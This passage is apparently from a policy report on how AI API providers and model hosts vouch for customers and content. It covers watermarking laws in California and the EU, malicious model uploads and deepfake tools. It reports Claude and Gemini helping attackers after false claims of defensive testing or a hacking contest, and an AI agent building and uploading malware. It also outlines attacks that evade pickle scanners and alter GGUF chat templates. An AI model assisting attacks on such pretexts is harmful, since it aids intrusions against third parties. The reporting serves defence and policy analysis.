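A second gap is harder to close. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI can see that a customer is probing a hospital's servers, but not whether the hospital agreed. It could ask for the contract, but it ordinarily relies on the customer's promise, as Lingo relied on Life's promise about phone numbers.

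When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, Botcrawl reported, it warned of limits on customers whose data it doesn't keep and on access through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose. It has since made some Daybreak models available through Amazon's cloud.

### What each check establishes

Suppose an app builder buys API access, and the owner of Harrow Lamps uses the app to make her brass-lamp picture.

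| Check on the app builder | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Somebody can pay, and a bank once accepted the cardholder | Whether the card is stolen; anything about the app's users |
| Business documents | A registered company exists, and the person applying may act for it | Who really controls the company; who its customers are |
| ID and selfie | A real person with genuine papers took part | Whether that person runs the account or lent their face |
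| Country and ownership rules | The customer's stated location and parent are acceptable | Hidden owners; where the app's users are |
| Vetted access | A reviewer found the customer and its stated purpose credible | Whether the customer keeps to that purpose |
| Monitoring of requests | What people ask for and what the model returns, so far as the provider looks | Who typed the request; what happens to the output |

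The provider can't learn from any of the first five that Harrow Lamps exists. An app builder can attach a code to each of its users so the provider can tell them apart, but the provider has to trust the app builder to assign the codes honestly.

### False accounts and resold access

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The aim was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used commercial proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

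That is about 670 exchanges per account, which is not suspicious for a business. Few accounts would have stood out alone, so Anthropic had to spot the pattern across them. It responded partly by tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had used most often. Google reported a similar attempt the same month, in which somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to reveal how it reasons.

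Resellers can also use a real customer's stolen login. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had collected customers' login details from public sources, used them to reach Microsoft's AI services and sold that access to others. The buyers got instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Even an accurate check on the account holder wouldn't have prevented this, because the customer wasn't the one sending the requests. OpenAI's hardware keys and lists of approved internet addresses are meant to stop this kind of theft.

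Attackers also lie about what they are doing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. The group told Claude that it worked for a cybersecurity firm and was carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic took ten days to work out the scale of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. That month, Google described a smaller example, in which Gemini refused to help an attacker but then did so when the attacker claimed to be competing in a hacking competition. Providers therefore need to do more than ask customers for their purpose.

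### Influence operations that providers caught late

Some customers break the rules with text that looks harmless. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covered two influence operations that did this in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI announced on 8 October that it had banned the accounts behind both. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so far that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, whose names appeared on nearly 100 articles, including republished ones, in about a dozen outlets.

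An identity check might have stopped the invented journalists from opening accounts in their own names. It would have done less against the research centre, which had real staff with real identity documents. Editors had already printed the articles by the time OpenAI banned the accounts, and a ban doesn't retract them. Revoking a phone carrier's certificate has the same weakness, since it can only stop future calls.

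In 2025, Anthropic found a customer using Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas for paying clients in several countries. Even knowing exactly who held the account would not have identified the clients, who stood to gain.

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. Nobody knows how many networks it missed, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often its checks fail. The count also depends on what the company chose to investigate and publish. Phone carriers face outside critics with their own data, such as ZipDX and the Industry Traceback Group. But outsiders can't sample an AI company's traffic, so they rely on the company's account or on noticing the output after somebody posts it.

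Threat reports also serve their publishers' interests. A company that describes a ban looks vigilant, and it can leave out cases that would embarrass it. Anthropic's account of distillation supports the export controls the company lobbies for. The reports are still worth having, since no law makes the companies publish them and several competitors publish less. They are good evidence that particular failures happened, but not of how many there were.

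### California's rules on hidden marks

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) passed in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start to 2 August 2026. The Act requires AI companies to put a hidden mark, which it calls a latent disclosure, in images, video and audio but not text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out the original duties. These lasted until 30 September, when another amendment, SB 1000, took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) compares the two versions.

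| | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users | Makers of any system publicly accessible in California |
| Visible label | The provider must offer users one | No duty |
| On granting a licence | The contract must make the licensee keep the marking ability | The provider must tell the licensee its duties under the Act |
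| If the provider knows that a licensee has removed the marking ability | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, end the licence or send a formal notice |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the provider revokes the licence | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using it, and report which |

If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. A provider no longer has to cut off a licensee at once, which is fairer to a customer that broke the marks by accident. The new rule also gives a regulator the licensee's name, which the old one didn't.

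The law's weak point is that the provider's duty begins only when it "knows that an identifiable third-party licensee" has changed the system, in the text CalMatters (2026) publishes. The law expressly doesn't require the provider to monitor or investigate. The earlier wording, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, also depended on knowledge. Unlike payment processors, which can't escape the FTC by failing to check, an AI provider that never checks may never have a duty to act under California's law.

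It is also unclear how well the licensing rule fits an API. Somebody who licenses a copy of a model can alter it to stop it marking its output. The lamp owner's app builder can't, because the model runs on the provider's servers. The app could still strip the mark when it saves the picture, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as modifying the system. The app builder might also be a covered provider itself, now that the law has no minimum number of users. The provider's own duty is clearer. The developer version of Sora that The Washington Post found producing unmarked videos in 2025 would be hard to defend under the current Act.

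The mark must include the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and an identifier, and must state whether the system created the file or only altered it. Cropping, resizing and colour changes don't count as alterations. Each provider must also offer a free tool that checks files for its own marks, or direct users to another company's tool. If the tool finds nothing, the file might have come from a different model or lost its mark.

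SB 1000 also forbids a provider from requiring personal information for access to its AI system beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Read literally, that could outlaw the ID checks described above, but it could also outlaw asking for a billing address, so legislators probably didn't mean it that way. A provider might also argue that a business customer isn't a "user". Until a court or the legislature settles this, a company that demands a passport from Californians runs some legal risk.

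The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a provider is in violation counts separately, so one violation that continues for a year comes to about $1.8 million. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and a buyer fooled by an unmarked picture gets nothing under the Act. SB 1000 ended pending suits over conduct that the new version allows. No enforcement action had become public by early December 2026. Separate duties for hosting sites and large platforms start in January 2027.

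### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rule is broader because it covers text as well as images, video and audio. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic output in a form that machines can read and detect. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The rule exempts systems that only help with ordinary editing and don't substantially change the user's input.

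The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed was in force by 29 July, postponed many of the Act's other duties but delayed the marking duty only briefly. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones from 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says companies don't have to mark material that was already circulating before August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible.

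The maximum fine for unmarked output is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 3% figure is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million, so the biggest providers can face far larger fines in the EU than in California. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7% for AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which were banned starting the same day. That ban covers the content itself, so providers can't comply by marking the images.

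The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to explain how companies can comply. Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. One part is for providers, and the other is for companies that use AI systems to publish deepfakes or text on matters of public interest. Providers who sign commit to more than one kind of mark, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. The drafters asked for several marks because no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements, a point also made in Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*. Platforms often strip metadata, while a watermark can survive but holds less information.

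About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on transparency of AI-generated content when CADE Project reported on it (*EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*). The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among those that signed the providers' part. Signing benefits a company because the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code (European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026)). It also makes marking AI-generated content a public promise, and a company that breaks a definite public promise is easier to sue in the US, as Yolo found.

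The legal duty for the lamp picture probably falls on the app builder if it sells the app under its own name, because Article 50(2) applies to the provider of the AI system, not simply to whoever trained the model. The builder will usually depend on the API provider to add the marks and will need to avoid removing them. CADE Project notes that companies supplying models or marking technology can also sign the providers' part of the code.

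Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says it started on 2 August and is shared between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Poland's AI office opened on 28 October and can inspect companies, order changes and impose fines. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the Polish office is the first national AI enforcer in the EU to be fully set up, and that common technical standards for marking are still unfinished. Three days after the second deadline, no fine for missing marks was publicly known.

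### What a provider can truthfully attest

The marks these laws require are statements about a model. Providers are in a good position to make those statements, but they lack the information needed to make others.

| Statement | Can the provider truthfully make it? |
|---|---|
| "This picture came from our model." | Yes, if it marked the picture or kept a record that matches it |
| "The request came through this account." | Yes, if it keeps logs and the app passes requests under its own account |
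| "This company owns the account." | Only if it checked, and only as well as it checked |
| "This person asked for the picture." | Rarely, if an app or a reseller stands in between, or if somebody stole the key |
| "The customer had permission." | It can truthfully report only that the customer promised |
| "The picture is an honest picture of the lamp." | No |

The first two statements are separate, and the public normally gets only the first. California's mark names the provider but not the customer, and the checking tool must not reveal personal information without consent. If an investigator asked, the provider could still use the identifier in the mark to find the account in its records. A provider that has agreed to keep no data about a customer may be unable to do this, so the customers who care most about privacy may also be the hardest to trace.

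A provider can recognise some dishonest requests more easily than it can confirm that a request is honest. Nothing in the lamp owner's prompt is suspicious, but a request to copy the president's voice or produce a government memo with a real minister's signature gives the provider reason to ask questions before the model answers.

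## What model hosts check and promise

A weights host can't question a suspicious request before the model answers, as an API provider can, because people download the model and run it on their own computers. If the owner of Harrow Lamps makes her brass-lamp picture this way, the host's records show only that somebody downloaded a file on a certain day.

An inference host is in much the same position as an API provider, because it runs the published model itself. It could filter requests, mark pictures and keep logs, though some inference hosts promise customers not to store their data.

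Some companies both host models and run them. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, stores files for download and also runs apps that its users publish. Civitai, which specialises in image models, has a picture generator on its site. Either company could see everything about a picture made on its site and nothing about one made with a downloaded copy of the same model.

### What a weights host can vouch for

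| Claim | What a host can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who uploaded the model | That the account holder controls an email address or a company's web domain | Who is behind an ordinary account |
| That the file is intact | That its hash or signature still matches | Whether the file was safe to begin with |
| That it contains no malicious code | Automated scans for known malware and risky instructions | New tricks, and how the model itself behaves |
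| What the description page says | Whether the page exists and lists the expected items | Whether the training data, test scores and permissions are as described |

Names don't reliably show who uploaded a model. Some software fetches models by account name and model name alone. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker could register an abandoned account name and upload a malicious model under the old model's name, which that software would then install.

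Model signing lets downloaders detect whether a model's files have changed since the publisher signed them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of its signing tool in April 2025. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. The downloader's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, so a swapped file fails the check. But the downloader has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign a malicious model with his own key and produce a valid signature.

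Scanning is meant to catch malicious models. Many older models use a Python format called pickle, which can run commands on a computer as soon as a program opens the file. Hugging Face scans uploads for such commands and promotes a safer format, safetensors, which holds only the model's numbers and some labels. A model in the safer format can still come with a separate malicious program.

### Malicious uploads that looked safe

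In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. The attackers had deliberately broken the pickle files. Python ran the harmful commands at the start of each file before reaching the broken part, but the scanner stopped at the error. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report, and the scanner's developers changed it to read damaged files.

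Hugging Face has since added scanners from outside companies. In October 2025 it also began comparing files with the records of VirusTotal, a malware database that Google owns. The check looks up each file's hash, so it can't help much with malware that nobody has submitted.

In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS uploaded to Hugging Face an imitation of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had just released for removing personal information from text. The attack did not rely on a clever file format. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that the page reached first place on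 the site's trending list in under 18 hours. The page also kept the link to OpenAI's real documentation. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it.

HiddenLayer suspected that the attackers had inflated the download count, according to Glitchwire, a less established source. If so, far fewer than 244,000 people were at risk, but the host's display was misleading. A trending list isn't a formal endorsement, but a hurried developer may well take first place on it as a sign that other people have tried the model safely.

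Two further cases came to light in November 2026. Düzgün, a security researcher, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes how the main campaign worked:

1. The attacker took a language model in GGUF, a common format for running models on a personal computer, and hid a Windows program after the last of the model's numbers, where the software that runs the model doesn't look.
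2. He published it with nothing yet in place to start the program.
3. He later changed the chat template, a short script in the file that arranges a user's message before the model reads it.
4. The new script made the model print a command that would unpack the hidden program. The user had only to trust the answer and run it.

A downloader who inspected the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. A scan result applies to only one version of a file, so a host needs to repeat the scan whenever the file changes. Hugging Face disabled the five models, but one copy was still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

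In the other case, an AI agent built malware. On 24 November, the software-security company JFrog caught it uploading a fake Llama model from a new account. The payload ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the operator's passwords. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded another malicious model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it (ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026)). The site disabled all 13 of the repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

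Estimates of how common malicious models are differ enormously. Düzgün's five are about 1.5 in every million repositories. In April 2025, Protect AI, one of the companies that scans for Hugging Face, reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models after scanning 1.41 million repositories, which is nearly 4%. But Protect AI included files that could run commands for innocent reasons, and JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, estimated that over 96% of the site's existing warnings were false alarms. Düzgün counted confirmed attacks, but the scan could detect only the techniques it was looking for, and it ran two days after Hugging Face had disabled JFrog's 13. The true rate is probably very low, and much closer to Düzgün's figure than to Protect AI's.

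Attackers can also use a host without hiding anything in a model. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* that, in December 2026, attackers posted thousands of pages on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub that offered game cheats but led visitors to malware. The pages benefited from the sites' good reputations.

### Civitai and models of real people

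In 2025, Civitai got into trouble over models that worked as described. Its users share LoRAs, small add-on files that let an image model produce a new style, object or face. It takes about 20 photographs of a woman and 15 minutes on a good home computer to make a LoRA that produces pictures of her. Civitai allowed LoRAs of real people but banned sexual pictures of them on the site.

Under that rule, Civitai could delete a sexual picture that somebody posted or block a request to its own generator, but it couldn't tell what people did with a LoRA on their own computers. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and about 96% of them depicted women. The download count doesn't show how many people made sexual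 images, but many of the models' descriptions and tags made that purpose plain.

In April 2025, payment companies forced Civitai to ban several kinds of extreme sexual content. In May, Civitai told users that its card processor would leave anyway, because the processor didn't want to serve a site that allowed AI-made explicit material. Card payments stopped on 23 May. That same week, Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people, whether sexual or not, citing new laws. A few days earlier, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent.

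The ban took the models off the site, but users had been saving copies. By July, 404 Media, a technology news site, had found more than 5,000 models of real people that users had moved from Civitai to Hugging Face. Civitai turned to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. In July it also blocked visitors from the UK, saying it could not afford to comply with the Online Safety Act.

The processor's departure gave the host a strong reason to act, as the card networks' rules do for adult sites, and within days the host acted on a problem that journalists had been describing since 2023. The departure also hurt people who had only made landscapes and cartoon characters. But the ban at least removed the models from the place where people were most likely to look for them, and someone who wants a deepfake of a classmate may not search very hard.

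The market for such tools continued. In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European research group, found that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, and that only 3% had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Nine tools are a small sample, though they were popular ones.

### California's rule for hosting sites

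From 1 January 2027, California will make hosts partly responsible for the hidden marks that its AI Transparency Act requires in pictures, video and audio. Under AB 853, a hosting platform "shall not knowingly make available" a generative system that doesn't add them. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) reproduces the text.

The Act defines a hosting platform as a website or app that makes source code or model weights available for download, paid or free. It sets no minimum size, so a student's web page could qualify. A company that only runs models for customers appears to fall outside the definition. It could check every picture for a mark, yet the hosting duty applies to the companies that never see one. (An inference host that made the model itself would have the maker's duties.)

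The hosting duty also expanded before it took effect. SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold for marking but left the hosting rule unchanged, so hosts must now consider almost any image, video or audio generator that is publicly accessible in California, including a hobbyist's.

Everything then depends on what a host knows. Suppose a company hosts 50,000 image models.

- One model's page advertises "watermark removed". If an employee has read the page, the company knows. If only its search software has indexed the page, a court would have to decide.
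- A researcher sends the company ten pictures from another model, along with a test showing that none has a mark. After someone reads that message, ignorance is hard to claim.
- The company's staff are aware that many downloadable image models don't mark their output, but haven't checked any particular one.

The last case is the most common and the most doubtful. In 2010, a federal appeals court in New York held that eBay wasn't liable for counterfeit Tiffany jewellery just for knowing that some sellers offered fakes. To be liable, eBay had to know about particular listings, though the court added that it couldn't deliberately avoid finding out. The case concerned trademark law, but a California court might well reason the same way. The host would have to know that the system placed no marks, but not that hosting it was illegal.

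AB 853 has no procedure for complaints, no deadline for removing a model and no safe harbour for a host that acts promptly. SB 1000 expressly frees a model's maker from any duty to investigate its licensees, but it doesn't mention hosts. Hosts probably have no duty to inspect every upload, since such a duty would make the word "knowingly" pointless, though a state lawyer could argue that the legislature left hosts out of the exemption on purpose.

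A cautious host could make each uploader tick a box saying that the model marks its output. This would be easy and would give the host something to show a court, but it would repeat Lingo's mistake of relying on Life's word. The host would do better to run the most popular image models, make a few pictures with each and test them for marks. California requires providers to offer free checking tools that other software can call, so a host could automate much of this. It couldn't test three million models, but downloads are concentrated on far fewer.

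Hosts face the Act's usual $5,000 penalty, but they are not on the list of companies for which each day counts as a new violation. One unmarked model left up for a year might therefore cost a host $5,000, a tiny fraction of what the model's maker could owe. The state could still argue that every model, or even every download, is a separate violation.

### Whether marks survive in a downloaded model

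A model on a company's server can mark its pictures reliably because users can't change the software, as they can when the model runs on their own computers. The first public version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, came with a program that added an invisible watermark to each picture, but users could turn it off by editing a line or two of code.

Signed metadata is harder still. Signing a content credential requires a private key, and if a developer shipped the key with the model, anyone who downloaded the model could sign any picture in the developer's name. People who build apps around the model can sign with their own keys, but someone running the model by itself has no reason to.

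A developer can also train the watermark into the model's weights, so that there is no separate step to delete. Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria demonstrated this for image models in 2023. The next year, a group at Duke University showed that further training could remove the watermark while keeping image quality about the same. This takes more skill than deleting a line of code, so it would stop many casual users but not a determined one, who could then upload the altered model for everyone else.

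California requires a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as technically feasible. The developer of a downloadable model could argue that no such mark is feasible yet. If a court agreed, the developer might lawfully publish a model with a weak mark, or perhaps none, and it would be hard to fault a host for offering it. The rule would have most force against uploaders who remove the mark from a marked model and advertise that they did so.

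### What the EU's nudification ban asks of hosts

The EU's ban on AI systems that make child abuse material, or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Jarovsky, a provider's system is illegal if making this material is its intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people report.

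An inference host that offers a model under its own name is probably a provider, and it can meet these conditions. It can refuse requests, check pictures before delivering them and close accounts. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of measures, and both depend on somebody running the system. The developer of a downloadable model can train it to refuse, but can't correct misuse on other people's computers.

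It is less clear whether the ban covers a site that hosts model weights. The ban applies to anyone who places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, which describes the person who publishes a nudification tool better than the site that stores it. A LoRA of an actress may not be an "AI system" by itself, since under the Act a model generally needs other components, such as an interface, to become one. Hosts do have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects them from liability for illegal material only if they don't know about it or act quickly once they do. A host that received a complaint about a nudification tool would therefore have to decide whether to remove it.

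The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)). It would help if the guidelines clarified whether a hosting site ever counts as placing a model on the market.

Open-source developers get no exemption here, although the Act exempts them from many other duties, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. Small companies have a lower cap on fines, €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is less, so a start-up with €2 million in sales would face at most €140,000.

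### Objections from open-source developers

Developers who publish models openly object most strongly to being held responsible for people they can't control. The German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April that developers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems don't expressly facilitate sexual deepfakes, shouldn't be liable when somebody else misuses or jailbreaks them. The final EU text partly addresses this objection. A developer whose model resists until a user substantially alters it has a good defence, and whoever publishes the altered version becomes responsible for it. But the text's terms "significant" and "adequate" are vague, and a volunteer can't hire a lawyer to interpret them.

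Another complaint is that the rules came before the tools needed to comply with them. The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed AB 853, called this the bill's "essential flaw" in a letter quoted in the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 853* (2025). The association has a point about signed metadata in downloadable models, since no later tool will let a developer hand out a key and keep it secret. The complaint is weaker for invisible watermarks, because even a fragile mark stays in place when people don't bother to remove it. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) makes a similar complaint about the EU ban. It accepts that the harms are real but says lawmakers rushed the ban through by the wrong process.

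Some people also fear that nervous hosts will remove lawful work. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had tags showing that their safeguards had been removed. Security researchers use such models to study attacks, and novelists use them because ordinary models may refuse to write violent scenes. Hugging Face has removed one that its publisher marketed for cyberattacks. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called these models "certainly problematic", though his company profits when customers worry about attacks. Hugging Face seems to have judged the model it removed by what the publisher advertised. This approach leaves most researchers alone, but it also encourages other publishers to avoid removal by making their descriptions less explicit.

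Open hosts let outsiders inspect what they offer, an advantage closed services can't match. Düzgün could examine every public model on Hugging Face without asking permission, and AI Forensics could test the site's most popular tools. A host that wants to keep this advantage could publish its own figures on what it scans, what it misses and how long it takes to act on a complaint.

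## Why false vouching persists, and which sanctions change it

Lingo could have checked its own records to see whether it had assigned the treasurer's number, and Nuvei could have closed Reimage's account when Microsoft documented the scam. But each company was earning money from its customer, and the people who stood to lose were strangers. Most vouching schemes share some version of this arrangement.

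### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What the voucher asserts | What it checks | Who pays the voucher | Who loses when it is false | Sanction on paper | Sanction applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller-ID grades | Who the caller is and, for an A, the right to the number | Often only the customer's promise | The caller or a reseller | The person called | Fines, loss of the signing token, removal from the FCC's database | Over 1,400 removals, nearly all for bad filings; $1 million from Lingo |
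| Camera credentials | That a camera took the picture | The product's design, mostly by its own maker | The photographer | Viewers, and photographers whose credentials the maker cancels | Revocation, loss of a place on the trust list | Nikon cancelled its own certificates; no known fine |
| US bank accounts | Who the holder is | Identity documents, and the company's word about its owners | The account holder | Victims of the crimes that the account serves | Fines and prosecution | Over $3 billion from TD Bank |
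| Card payments | Who the merchant is and what it sells | Documents, a blacklist, dispute rates | The merchant | The merchant, then its processor, then its bank | Refunds, network fines, FTC action | Routine refunds; $4.85 million from Nuvei |
| UK bank transfers | Who the account holder is | Identity, and increasingly incoming payments | The account holder | The two payment firms, up to a cap | Refunds regardless of fault | £316 million in 18 months |
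| Cloud computing | Who the customer is and where its parent company is | Little, except under the chip-export rules | The customer | Victims of attacks; national security | Export fines, loss of chip supplies | None known under the 2026 rules |
| AI API providers | That their model made a file; sometimes who the customer is | A payment card, and identity documents for some customers | The customer | The person deceived | California and EU fines for missing marks | None known |
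| Model hosts | That the uploader controls an account and the file passed a scan | Files, by automated scanning | Often not the uploader, since many uploads are free | Downloaders, and people in deepfakes | California penalties from January 2027 | None known by law; Civitai lost its card processor |

The last column is a poor measure of how common false vouching is, because an empty cell can mean that nobody looked. The other columns are more useful. The relying party seldom pays the voucher or has a contract with it. Card payments and UK bank transfers are the only rows in which the companies that handled the payment must refund the victim even if they were not careless.

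### When checking pays

A company doesn't have to be especially dishonest to skip its checks. Suppose a phone carrier, payment processor or AI company takes on many new customers, a few of whom intend to cheat people. Five quantities matter:

- *c* is the cost of checking one customer;
- *b* is the share of customers who are bad;
- *r* is the revenue that each bad customer brings in;
- *p* is the chance that taking on a bad customer leads to a penalty;
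- *F* is the size of that penalty.

If the company checks everybody, it spends *c* on each customer. It also turns the bad ones away, which costs it *b* × *r* per customer in lost revenue. If it checks nobody, it can expect to pay *b* × *p* × *F* per customer in penalties. Checking therefore pays only when

*c* + *b*·*r* < *b*·*p*·*F*

In an invented example, a check costs $20, 2% of customers are bad, and each bad customer brings in $5,000. Checking then costs an average of $120 per customer, which is $20 for the check plus 2% of $5,000 in lost revenue. The fine is $1 million, the amount Lingo paid.

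| What the company faces | Cost of checking | Expected cost of not checking | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine, with a 1% chance per bad customer | $120 | $200 | Yes |
| The same fine, with a 0.3% chance | $120 | $60 | No |
| Half of a $15,000 loss on every bad customer | $120 | $150 | Yes |

The fine stops working when the chance falls below 0.6%, or about one bad customer in 167.

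Most of the $120 is lost revenue. At a 0.3% chance the company wouldn't want to check even if checks were free, because it would give up $100 in revenue to avoid $60 in penalties. This is a reason for caution about technical fixes such as delegate certificates for phone numbers, which would help a carrier that wants to grade calls honestly but wouldn't give a carrier that profits from bad traffic a reason to do so.

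### Fines, exclusion and shared losses

A regulator can make checking worthwhile by catching more bad customers or by raising the fine. With a 0.3% chance of a penalty, the fine in the example would have to exceed $2 million. Larger fines work only against companies that can pay them. If a shell company has $40,000 in the bank, its *F* is roughly $40,000, whatever fine the statute sets. Being able to pay a large fine isn't enough either, since TD Bank could afford to pay billions and still didn't monitor most of its transactions.

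Exclusion can cost a company far more than a fine, but its effect depends on how well newcomers are checked. If the owners can return under a new name, as some phone carriers reportedly have, the penalty is only the cost of setting up another company.

Under loss sharing, the victim reports the loss herself to get her money back, so the sanction doesn't depend on an investigator finding the bad customer. In the example, the company's share has to exceed 40% of the loss before checking is profitable. UK payment firms each bear about half of the loss, and the rule there probably reduced fraud.

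Loss sharing works only if somebody notices the loss and can price it, and if the companies that share it are solvent. A buyer knows that she sent £900 to a shop that didn't exist. But nobody can put a price on the harm to a New Hampshire voter who heard a fake of the president's voice, and a woman may never learn that somebody has made a deepfake of her.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a check catches every bad customer. If it catches only 40%, then under loss sharing it saves the company 40% of $150, or $60. It also costs $60, which is $20 for the check plus 40% of the $100 in revenue. A less accurate check would cost the company more than it saves.

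Fault-based liability can have a worse effect. Suppose investigators excuse any company that carried out a reasonable-looking check, and a token check catches one bad customer in ten. With a 1% chance of a fine, the company can remove the whole $200 risk with either a token check at $30 per customer or a thorough one at $120, so it will choose the token check. Lingo's one-page form looks a lot like a token check. Under loss sharing, the token check would save only $15, so the company would do better with the thorough one. A regulator that relies on fault therefore has to judge how good the checks are, as the FCC did when it rejected Lingo's form.

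**Reputation.** A company that vouches carelessly may lose customers, which adds to *F*. The designers of the caller-ID system counted on this. Reputation probably works best when the customer wants the statement to be credible. Nikon's photographers needed editors to trust their credentials, and Nikon acted within days without a regulator's order. A robocaller wants an A-level attestation to get its calls through, so it is satisfied with a carrier that gives one to anybody.

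*Intermediaries Revisited*, a working paper on certification markets, disputes that certifiers who stay in business for years will protect their good names, as economists have often hoped. It notes repeated allegations of laxity and self-dealing against even the most established certifiers. Its main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

If a check wrongly turns away one honest customer in a hundred, and each would have brought in $300, the company loses about $3 per applicant, which it hardly notices. A small shop left without its phone line or bank account may lose much more, but the company doesn't count that loss.

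The company's third choice is de-risking, which means refusing a whole group without checking anyone. In the example, this becomes the cheapest option when an honest customer brings in less than about $20.

Checking everybody can also be wasteful. If only one customer in a thousand were bad, a $20 check on each would prevent an average loss of $15 per customer. This is another reason to focus the FCC's proposed customer checks on high-volume callers.

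### Gatekeepers and the honest customers they lose

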